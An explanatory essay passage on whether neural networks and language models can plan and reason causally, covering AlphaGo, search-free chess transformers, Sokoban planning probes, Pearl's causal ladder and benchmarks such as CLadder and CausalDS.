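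The network has two learning processes. The outer one adjusts the connections slowly, by model-free reinforcement learning. The inner one runs in the network's changing activity and learns within an episode. In another task, the inner process learned at rates thousands of times higher than the outer one's setting of 0.00005. In a task modelled on a 1940s experiment with monkeys, the best networks, 14 of 50, needed only one trial to find out which of two unfamiliar pictures brought a reward.

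The planner's pattern is weaker evidence of planning in a trained network than in a person who is new to the task. The network was trained on the same structure in many episodes, so it could have stored a rule such as "if blue seems good at the moment, choose B", which produces the right choices without calculating where B leads. Wang and Kurth-Nelson ruled out one simpler model-free explanation by examining the influence of rewards several rounds back, but their analysis does not show that the network looks ahead. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, claims only that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the training method and "exploits consistent task structure".

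*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found that a language model given the two-step task as text made choices that followed the planner's pattern. Here, too, we cannot tell from the choices alone how the system arrived at them.

### Could a single function play Go?

AlphaGo raised the same issue on a larger scale. In 2017, Darwiche wrote that nobody yet knew whether a function that plays Go competitively could be small enough to store and learn. AlphaGo's developers, Silver, Huang and colleagues, had written in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) that optimal play was so complex that it appeared infeasible to approximate directly with a network.

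AlphaGo combined several parts:

- a policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, which gives the probability of each move and predicted the expert's move 57% of the time;
- a stronger policy network, which started as a copy of the first and improved by playing against earlier versions of itself;
- a value network, trained on 30 million positions from the stronger network's games, which estimates who will win;
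- a fast but less accurate policy, which picks a move in two millionths of a second;
- a tree search, which uses the rules of Go to work out the position after each move.

The search runs many simulations from the current position. Each one follows moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves that the first policy network rates as likely and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the value network estimates the winner, and the fast policy plays the game to its end to give a second estimate. The program averages these results for every move along the way. When the simulations end, it plays the move it has visited most often.

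Results from 2016 already suggested that a network could play well without search. The stronger policy network won 85% of its games this way against Pachi, the best open-source Go program of the time. Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and played at the level of a good amateur.

In October 2017, three months after Darwiche's paper, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, playing whichever move the network rated most probable. The table uses Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

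| Program | Searches while playing? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

By these ratings, the network alone would win about 37% of its games against the program that had beaten a professional 5–0. A single function can therefore be a strong Go player, which answers Darwiche's question for that standard of play. But adding search to the same network raised its rating by more than 2,100 points.

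The function's strength also came from search. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran a search before every move, and the network learned to predict the move probabilities that the search produced. A better network then made the next search stronger. The trained function quickly approximates results that a planner had computed slowly using an exact model of the game.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made this transfer from search to function in one step. They took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. Computing the resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single computer process about 24 years. They trained transformers to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the network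 rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position the network has never seen. The network was also tested on chess puzzles, each of which required the whole correct sequence of moves. It solved 95.4% of them, though only 1.33% of the puzzles began with a position from the training data.

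Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. The tournament ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess rating, which comes from games against people.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | 2,299 | Not tested |
| Stockfish 16, as used to label the training data | Does not apply | 2,711 |

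The figures without search for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, are for their value networks, which did better than their policy networks. Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, enough for each to score more than 90% against the same network without search. The transformer remained about 400 points below the program used to train it.

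Some of its weaknesses are typical of a system that has no plan. In a winning position, several moves may all look certain to win, and the network chose among them more or less at random. Because it kept no record of which winning approach it had been following, it sometimes switched between approaches and ended up with a draw. To avoid this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the network rated its five best moves above 99%. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little help from a planner at the end of won games.

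"Without search" means that no program around the network tries out sequences of moves. The network could still look ahead within its own layers. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, mention earlier work that found evidence of this in a chess-playing network.

Later networks evaluate positions more accurately. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes those built by Leela's developers, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these outperform their own at a similar size while using less computation. In one tournament game, Leela used such a network to build a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break, and drew from a losing position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its own position as easily winning, and its estimate stayed clearly winning for more than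 100 moves. Leela was also searching, but its network identified the fortress that Stockfish's much longer search had missed.

A function can reach grandmaster level without planning, but the strongest chess programs still combine the two, working out consequences move by move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a computer-chess scale that is not comparable with either scale above.

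### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

AlphaGo Zero and the chess transformer learned from the results of search. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban without search results, by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps of play. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

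The agent's network holds a list of numbers for each square of the grid and updates these lists three times in each of its three layers before every move. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents behave like planners. For example, they solve more puzzles if they have to wait a few steps before moving. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent really forms plans. They defined a plan as a sequence of future actions that the agent evaluates by their predicted consequences and that influences what it does.

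They used the same two tests as the Othello studies. First, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activity than when given only the visible board. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps.

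The researchers then altered the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the long route after they altered the last layer. The control changes were equally large but in random directions.

| Altered plan | Change based on the probe | Random change |
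|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the agent uses these plans to decide where to go. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues show examples of it also planning in situations unlike its training, including puzzles with extra boxes or with walls that appear or disappear during play. A new wall resembles the roadblock in Pearl's example of the traveller, and unlike the Manhattan networks, this agent can see the change and plan around it. These are selected examples without success rates, so they show that the agent can replan but not how reliably it does so.

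In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in another Sokoban network trained without a model. Some of the numbers for each square represent predictions such as "a box here will go left". The connections between neighbouring squares encode how each push changes a box's position, which lets the network extend a route one square at a time. Where a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps, so that another route can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these connections as part of a learned transition model.

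This resembles the fixed circuit for 30 roads, whose wiring also follows the map, but the Sokoban network learned its route-finding rule from training on reward.

The design did help, because the network's layout matches the grid and it repeats its calculations, both of which suit a search that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

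### What an explicit learned model gains

If model-free training can produce planning, the case for building in a learned predictor depends on whether it makes learning more efficient or better. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* mentions that an agent can use such a predictor to plan when choosing an action, or to improve its policy by practising in simulated experience. MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, takes the first approach, and the Dreamer series takes the second.

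MuZero runs the same kind of tree search as AlphaZero, but it learns its own model instead of receiving the rules. The model predicts only what the search needs, which is the reward, the likely winner or future score, and the promising moves. It does not reconstruct the board or the screen. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go and chess and also learned Atari video games. A successor, EfficientZero, exceeded the average human score across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play in each. The model-free DQN needed roughly 500 times as much experience to reach a similar level.

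Dreamer learns a model of how its environment changes and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. Its third version learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task with many intermediate steps, without human examples. Dreamer 4, released in 2025, learned to do this without acting in the real game during training. It learned its model only from recordings of human play and trained its policy inside that model.

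These results support using explicit models where real experience is hard to collect, as it is for robots, but they do not show that an agent needs one to learn efficiently. In 2023, a model-free agent called BBF reached about the same level as EfficientZero on the same Atari test, although its training also included predicting its own future internal states. According to Bush and colleagues, the type of model-free agent they studied outperforms MuZero at Sokoban. An explicit model can be wrong or poorly suited to a task, and its errors then affect the agent's plans.

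### Pearl's "level one and three-fourths"

In an interview with his co-author, the journalist Dana Mackenzie, Pearl accepted that reinforcement learning trains machines on interventions, but placed it only at "level one and three-fourths" of his three levels (Mackenzie 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). A chess program can learn from many games that one move gives a better chance of checkmate than another. But in Pearl's view, without a causal model it cannot use this to infer anything about a third move it has not tried, or combine interventions to work out what happens if it does both A and B.

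Both points are true of the Q-learning agent in the maze. It has a separate number for each corridor, so it can't learn about a third corridor from its experience of two others. When it fails to go right at once, it is also failing to combine what it knows about the corridor with what it knows about the room.

A trained network, by contrast, does not store a separate number for each case. The chess transformer rates moves in positions it has never seen, where it cannot have tried any of them. This evidence against Pearl is indirect because the network learned from Stockfish's estimates rather than by reinforcement learning, and because the kinds of move were familiar even though the positions were new. A knight, for example, moves the same way on every board. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studies a similar network on positions unlike its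 training data and interprets the results as a sign that it can combine familiar elements in new ways.

The Sokoban agents are better evidence, since they learned from reward alone. Their network uses the same connections for every square, so what it learns about pushing a box left in one place applies everywhere, including squares where it has never pushed one. This works only if the rules are the same across the grid, an assumption the designers built into the network. Pearl would call this assumption part of a template, and Bengio would call it an inductive bias.

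Pearl's second point covers two kinds of combination. If A comes before B, an agent can combine them by predicting where A leads and then what B does there. The maze planner does this, and so does the Sokoban agent when it joins single pushes into a route for a new puzzle. The theorem on multi-step goals implies that an agent able to do this well enough across many goals has learned the transition probabilities.

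The result of doing A and B at the same time is harder to predict. Suppose 50% of patients recover without treatment, 60% with drug A alone and 60% with drug B alone. With both drugs, 70% will recover if the benefits add up, but it might be 20% if the drugs interact badly. Separate trials of the two drugs cannot distinguish these cases, and neither can a causal graph, which has an arrow from each drug to recovery in both. Predicting the result requires either data on patients who took both drugs or an assumption about how the effects combine. A full structural causal model contains such an assumption in its equation for recovery, and a neural network makes one implicitly when it extends a pattern to a new combination. Either assumption can be wrong, so Pearl is right that experience with A and B separately is not enough, but this limit applies to every learner.

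His verdict therefore applies to a model-free method that stores each case separately, not to everything reinforcement learning can produce. It may even be too low for Sokoban, because the game is fully deterministic, and in such systems correct answers about interventions also settle the counterfactual questions. An agent that had learned all the rules would have the information to determine whether a lost puzzle could still have been solved if the agent had pushed a different box, although nobody has tested these agents on such questions.

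A direct test would withhold certain actions, or certain pairs of actions, throughout training and then measure how well the agent predicts their results. The study by Lampinen and colleagues came close. Their agent ran experiments on combinations of variables it had never seen the expert test, but it learned by imitation and could observe each result before choosing. The Sokoban studies used new arrangements of familiar pushes. A test much closer to Pearl's untried move would require an agent that had only ever pushed boxes to work out what happens when it pulls one.

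## Tests of language models on causal questions

Unlike a Sokoban agent, which learns about boxes only by pushing them, language models learn mostly from what people have written, including a great deal about causes. In 2023 this led Pearl to withdraw part of his argument. When Mackenzie asked whether AI programs still worked only at the level of association, Pearl answered that the restrictions between the levels "do not hold anymore", because the data are now text, and text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. A program can report what a drug does by citing a trial, without processing the trial's data. Pearl compared this to learning from teachers who have never done an experiment and know only what they have read.

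The theorem that observations alone do not determine the effect of an action still holds, but it applies to recorded values of variables, not to statements about causes.

Pearl tested ChatGPT on an example from *The Book of Why*. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen fire, and a prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not fired. The three-step procedure for counterfactuals gives the answer. We infer from the shots that the captain gave the signal (abduction). We then stop the first rifleman from shooting and change nothing else (action). The second rifleman still receives the signal and fires, so the prisoner dies anyway (prediction).

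ChatGPT at first digressed, for example by saying that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner. It finally answered that the prisoner would still be dead because either shot was enough to kill him, and correctly called this overdetermination. Pearl graded this answer A+.

The final answer refers to "additional information" that each soldier always fires on a signal and that one shot is enough to kill. Pearl had apparently supplied these rules, and ChatGPT could have deduced the conclusion from them. But the book had been in print for five years, so ChatGPT may instead have repeated something people had written about the example. We can't tell which from the dialogue.

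Pearl did not think that ChatGPT had a causal model, or any structure into which it could fit new knowledge. He expected that it would have to be prompted again from scratch for a problem with the same causal structure as the firing squad, such as one about inoculations. "It won't generalize," he said. For example, suppose a patient has had two vaccines, each of which is enough to prevent a disease. Anyone who has understood the firing squad problem can see that the patient would have been protected without the first vaccine.

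In January 2026, Pearl said on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense (*AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, 2026) that language models "summarize world models, authored by people like you and me" and do not discover those models from data. For example, they receive doctors' interpretations of a medical treatment, which already rely on a model of the disease, and not the hospital's records. Harris asked whether one could put in the data as well. Pearl replied that the levels set a limit here, because one cannot get causation from correlation. He called language models a step, but said that AI with human-level general abilities would require a fundamental breakthrough and not just more data and larger models.

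### Recall and the causal parrots argument

These statements involve three abilities of a language model that need separate tests: recalling causal facts that somebody has written down, such as that smoking causes lung cancer; reasoning correctly from a causal graph and numbers supplied in a question; and drawing causal conclusions from raw data.

Recall alone can produce high scores. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues tested language models on several causal tasks. Wu and Yu (2025) report in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that the models scored 97% at deciding which of two variables causes the other, 92% on counterfactual questions, and 86% at identifying the necessary and sufficient causes of an event in a described situation. All three scores were higher than those of existing methods.

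The 97% mainly measures recall. Ordinary methods for finding causes use measurements of the two variables, while a language model can use their names. Anyone who knows what "altitude" and "temperature" mean can say which affects the other without seeing any measurements. Wu and Yu call this knowledge-based causal reasoning. The other two tasks also require reasoning about a described situation, though everyday knowledge helps with both.

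Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, propose an explanation for such successes. They define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables encode causal facts about other causal models. In the headache example, the variables were taking a tablet and feeling pain. In a meta-model, one variable might be whether a text contains the claim that tablets relieve headaches, and another might be the advice it contains for someone in pain. These two vary together across many texts, so a learner limited to association can learn the connection and correctly answer a question about an intervention. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this happens whenever a language model succeeds at causal inference. The model would then be reciting causal knowledge like a parrot, and their experiments suggested that the models of the time did even this poorly.

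The conjecture explains how a model trained on associations between words can correctly answer questions about actions without contradicting any theorem. But texts contain methods as well as facts. A textbook with twenty examples of adjusting for a confounder also contains correlations between causal statements, and a learner that picks up the pattern can apply it to a new case. The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained on recordings learned such a method. So the question is whether language models can handle causal systems that nobody has described before.

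Testing a language model on recent material makes it less likely that the answers were in its training data. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test made from recent BBC and Guardian articles and made-up causes and effects. The articles become less useful over time, because later models may have been trained on them. Invented systems give better protection, at least until the test becomes popular and could end up in training data too.

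### A question in the style of CLadder

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and others released in 2023, tests reasoning from a given causal model. A program picks a causal graph with yes-or-no variables, fills in the probabilities and computes the correct answer. It then uses templates to write the problem as a yes-or-no question in English. The ten types of question cover all three of Pearl's levels. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, each question supplies the graph and the numbers, so CLadder does not test whether a system can find them.

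Here is an invented question of this kind:

*In a village, living by the river affects whether people take a tonic and whether they catch a fever. Taking the tonic affects whether they catch a fever. Away from the river, 20% of people who don't take the tonic catch a fever, and 10% of those who do. By the river, the figures are 60% and 40%. Of all villagers, 40% live by the river. The tonic is popular with 75% of people by the river and 25% of the others, who take it regularly. Will taking the tonic increase the chance of fever?*

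Location is a confounder, so we weight each group's fever rate by its share of the village:

Nobody takes the tonic: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36

Everybody takes it: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.22

The tonic lowers the chance of fever by 14 percentage points, so the correct answer is no. A system that relied on association would answer yes, because 30% of the people who take the tonic catch a fever, compared with about 27% of those who don't.

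In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested a range of models on them. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Answers at once | Reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

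Other reasoning models had reached a similar level by 2025. On a sample of 100 questions, *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1, 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 and 92.2% for o3-mini. When CLadder came out, its developers concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

### Shortcuts in the questions

Clarke and colleagues argue that these scores are not evidence of causal reasoning. One can correctly answer no to the tonic question by comparing only the first two figures, 20% and 10%, and noticing that the question contains the word "increase". This shortcut ignores the river and the other five figures. It would fail if the fever rates by the river were 40% without the tonic and 70% with it, because the tonic would then raise the overall chance of fever from 28% to 34%. But CLadder seldom produces such cases, and comparing two figures gives the right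 answer to nearly every question about average effects.

To see how far such shortcuts go, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were superficial features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase". It scored 86.8%, better than GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning. They also trained four small open models on published CLadder questions. The models scored between 52% and 64% before training, and all four exceeded 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

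CLadder's questions have been public since 2023, and people have copied them to many places on the web. Clarke and colleagues therefore think recent models most likely learned the patterns from examples in their training data. New questions from the same program do not prevent this, because they contain the same patterns.

When they then deleted the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered it further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, even though the questions no longer gave enough information to calculate the answer.

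The small drop after deleting the graph is less damaging than it looks, because the tonic question would still give fever rates by location and tonic use, and tonic use by location. That is enough for a reader to guess how the variables are connected. Without the graph, the answer is strictly undetermined, but the model must answer yes or no. The second result is more serious because it suggests that part of each model's score comes from familiar wording or from knowing the usual direction of such effects. A more realistic baseline for CLadder is therefore between 61% and 71%, not 50%. Reasoning models score well above that when they are given all the figures.

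Some of the study's results count against shortcuts explaining the rest. Some questions test collider bias, which makes two independent coins look related if we consider only the cases in which a bell rings. The correct answer to these questions depends entirely on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect", and the random forest got all of them right. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should have found them easy too, but with reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored only 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69.7%.

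The opposite happened on counterfactual questions about deterministic systems, such as the firing squad. The random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 94% with reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 62.2% when it answered immediately and 88.9% when it reasoned first. Exposure to CLadder in training does not explain this improvement, since the same model produced both scores. The most plausible explanation is that writing out the steps let it work out the answers.

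Small changes in wording can still change a model's answers. GPT-5.2 had always answered one question correctly, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer wrongly almost every time. It answered a nearly identical question correctly in only 8% of attempts. These were simple questions about overall probabilities. GPT-5.2 gets 74.9% of such questions right without reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the instability probably affects mainly answers given without reasoning.

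Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on CounterBench, another team's set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. The random forest scored 79.1%.

This is the best evidence that success on CLadder does not transfer, but it is hard to interpret. The commercial models were told to answer in one word, and it would be odd if three years of progress had not improved their ability. The random forest's score also shows that superficial features can predict answers on CounterBench. If the commercial models had relied on the same features in CLadder, they should have done better than chance on CounterBench, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. It would help to know what the models wrote when they reasoned and whether they interpreted the questions as CounterBench's developers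 intended.

### Conclusions from correlations, experiments and raw data

Corr2Cause tests one step in learning causes from data. Instead of data, the model gets exact statements about which variables are correlated, and must infer what they imply about causes. For example, suppose A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and B are independent but become dependent once C is known. Then A causes C if no relevant variable is missing, as with the two coins and the bell. In general, according to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), a model must work out the whole class of graphs that fit the stated correlations.

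Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built more than 200,000 such problems and tested seventeen models, which did little better than chance. Training on the problems helped only superficially. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that RoBERTa-Large, a small language model from 2019, scored about 95% on a measure that penalizes both missed causes and false alarms, but failed when the variables were renamed or the statements reworded. Renaming the variables doesn't change which graphs fit, so the model had not learned the method.

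A language model can also gather its own evidence. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) describes experiments with a "blicket detector", a device that responds when the right objects are on it. One kind of rule requires only a single right object, while the other requires two or more together and is usually harder for adults to discover. Adults did much better when they could choose what to test than in earlier studies where they only watched, though they still needed more tests for the combined rule. Some language models came close to human accuracy, but they chose less informative tests, and many also had more difficulty with the combined rule. This is a very small-scale example of using interventions to discover a rule that was not stated in advance.

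In real analysis, an analyst has to combine what is known about a subject with a table of imperfect measurements. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests language models on this task as agents that write and run code. A program generates a causal model and data from it, and a language model writes a story that describes the causal graph in ordinary terms. The agent receives the story and the data but has no internet access. Some questions have no determinate answer, and the agent scores a point on these only if it says so.

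In one example, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The agent has to say either which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation, or that the effect is not identifiable. The subsidy is an instrument, like the random invitations in an earlier example, so without further assumptions it does not determine the average effect over all farmers.

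The table shows how often five of the twelve agents correctly answered questions with a definite right or wrong answer, including decisions to abstain. The "realistic" exam follows the mix of problems in real datasets, and the hard exam contains more difficult causal questions and noisier data.

| Agent | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
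| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Safety filters blocked some of Claude Fable 5.1's tasks on the realistic exam, and Leban and colleagues left stories that triggered refusals out of the hard exam.

All twelve agents recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed in judging what could be concluded from it. Their most common reasoning error was treating an unidentifiable effect as identifiable, usually because of an instrument. Even models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

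Agents had a different problem with numerical estimates. The ranges they gave should have contained the true effect 95% of the time, but did so less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was in the right place but too narrow. This weakness kept GPT-6 Astra from leading on the hard exam, where GLM 5.3 had the best overall score.

These results bear on Harris's question about putting in the data. The agents get their causal assumptions from the story, not from correlations. Like Pearl's inference engine, they combine assumptions, a question and data, and the best agents usually identify cases where these are not enough for an answer. Pearl is right that hospital records alone would not settle the effect of a treatment, but a language model trained on the medical literature can draw on that literature as well.

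Language models may also recall published results for well-known datasets instead of estimating them. Researchers often test methods on data from a job-training programme that raised earnings by $1,794, a figure that many papers repeat. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a control in which the developers resample the data, rename the columns and change the participants' earnings so that the true effect is a different amount. An agent that still reports $1,794 must be recalling it. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) uses real datasets and scores the choice of method separately from the calculation, so graders can detect a bad argument even when the number is correct. On real data, though, graders can compare an estimate only with other analysts' results, because nobody knows the true effect.

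### Does the structure carry over to a new problem?

Pearl's prediction about inoculations means that a language model will fail when the story changes, even if the causal structure stays the same. RoBERTa-Large fits this prediction, since renaming the variables was enough to make it fail at Corr2Cause.

Recent models do about as well on causal questions with unfamiliar content as on ordinary ones. The CLadder benchmark has versions with invented words for the variables and versions with causal relations that contradict common sense. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the invented words, 95.2% on the relations that contradict common sense, and 94.7% on the ordinary questions that Clarke and colleagues generated. A model that recited facts about familiar causes would do badly on the first two. But these versions use the same sentence templates as the rest of CLadder, so a model that had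 learned the templates' patterns would also do well.

CausalDS is a stricter control because it has no fixed templates for its stories and builds new graphs by joining smaller ones. Leban and colleagues also swapped the stories and variable names, keeping everything else the same, and the results remained stable. GPT-6 Astra's performance on this material is hard to explain as recitation. The graphs consist of standard parts that textbooks discuss at length, such as a confounder or a chain of causes, but the model still had to apply them to new cases, which Pearl said ChatGPT could not do.

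So the prediction was too pessimistic about later systems, at least for problems of this size. Pearl's point that people keep updating their model of the world holds up better as a contrast, because a language model normally starts each conversation with the same parameters. It can use a new causal rule from the prompt, but it does not retain the rule for later conversations unless somebody trains it further or gives it a memory.

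In the same interview, Pearl described science as making local changes to a theory and testing the result, as Einstein did with Newton's physics. He said that machines could not yet do this. Most causal benchmarks supply a finished model, so they don't test this ability, though the blicket detector tests it on a small scale.

All these tests examine the models' answers, so they do not establish whether a network's internal activity contains a causal graph. That would take experiments like those on the Othello networks.

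### Language models and explicit causal engines

The philosophers Wu and Yu draw a stronger conclusion from the success of language models. GPT-4 has no causal inference engine and learned from correlations between pieces of text, yet it answers questions at all three levels. In their view, this refutes Pearl's claim that programs of this kind cannot get beyond the level of association. They think that Pearl was arguing against statisticians who want to extract everything from data, and that he overlooked the causal knowledge already in text.

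This is a fair objection to what Pearl said about deep learning in 2018, and he has largely accepted it. The objection does not affect his argument about systems given only observations of the variables.

Wu and Yu distinguish between showing causal abilities and having them, and they do not conclude that structural causal models are obsolete. They compare a language model to the person in John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. They also allow for the more radical possibility that causal inference is itself only a very abstract form of pattern recognition, and tests of a model's answers cannot decide between these views.

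Their practical argument does not depend on that question. Drawing the graph has always been the hardest part of using Pearl's methods, because a researcher may not know enough about the subject to choose among the graphs that fit the data, or may forget an important variable. A language model can suggest graphs, point out problems in one that a person has drawn and supply knowledge from other fields. An explicit causal model is still necessary when the answer depends on quantities that nobody can judge by intuition. In the tonic example, a language model might supply the fact that people by the river catch more fevers, but the size of the tonic's effect has to be calculated from data with the adjustment formula.

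*CLadder* had already introduced a simple version of this combination, called CausalCoT, which prompts a language model to follow the steps of a causal engine. As *CounterBench* (2025) describes it, the model extracts the graph, classifies the question, collects the relevant figures and writes the problem in formal terms before solving it. The language model still performs every step itself, so it can make a mistake at any of them.

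Leban and colleagues used existing causal software to work out which effects in CausalDS were identifiable. Given a graph, such software applies the rules of the do-calculus and related methods, and does not rely on an instrument just because it looks promising. The agents read the graph from the story almost without error, and made most of their reasoning errors at the next step. They could have avoided many of these errors by passing their graphs to the same software.

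## What deployed systems show about the claim on human-level AI

In 2017, Darwiche listed several tasks that fitted functions could not yet do well, which gives a list to compare later systems against. Machine translation gave readers the gist of a page but, Darwiche wrote, could "fail badly on novel text". Darwiche also noted that speech recognition often failed when people had an accent or said something unusual, and asked whether deep learning systems could answer science questions as well as a competent middle-school pupil.

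### Translation, school science and speech

AI systems met the school science standard first. Darwiche had in mind a competition that the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015, in which the winning program answered about 59% of the questions correctly. In 2019, the institute's program Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions that had no diagrams on New York State's eighth-grade science exam. By late 2025, leading language models also scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the relevant subject answer correctly about 70% of the time.

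Machine translation now conveys much more than the gist of a text, at least between widely written languages. In 2024, a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best in most language pairs at WMT, the field's annual competition. The organisers still wrote in the title of their report that machine translation was "not solved yet", and a year later they called for an end to testing on easy texts.

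Progress is least complete for unusual speech. In a 2025 competition, systems transcribed recordings of people with conditions that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. The best system got about 8% of the words wrong, compared with about 2% for good systems on clear recordings of people reading aloud. An 8% error rate is low enough to be useful, but these speakers still get worse service than others.

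Deployed systems show that functions people can store and train can perform tasks on which Darwiche thought the systems of 2017 fell short. These functions are far larger than the networks of that time, and a language model may evaluate its function thousands of times before it answers. But these abilities tell us little about Pearl's argument, because a system can learn the effects of some actions from text. For example, a school question about what happens to a plant put in a dark cupboard asks about the effect of an action, and textbooks contain the answer.

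### Three tests of AI research

Research is a better test, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about causes and decide which experiments to run. AI research suits agents particularly well, since they can do all of it on a computer. Changing one part of a training method and measuring the result is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

Three studies tested agents on such work, using different tasks and standards: *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

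| Study | Task | Feedback during the work | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Get the best score on a defined problem | A score for each successful experiment | The best attempt by a recruited expert |
| Owen and Bye | Invent a better training method | Results of the agent's own training runs | A published method the models had not seen |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer an open question in a paper | Reviews written by AI | The standard of a leading conference |

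TasteVal consists of eight problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, carries out the experiment and reports the score. The model then plans its next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

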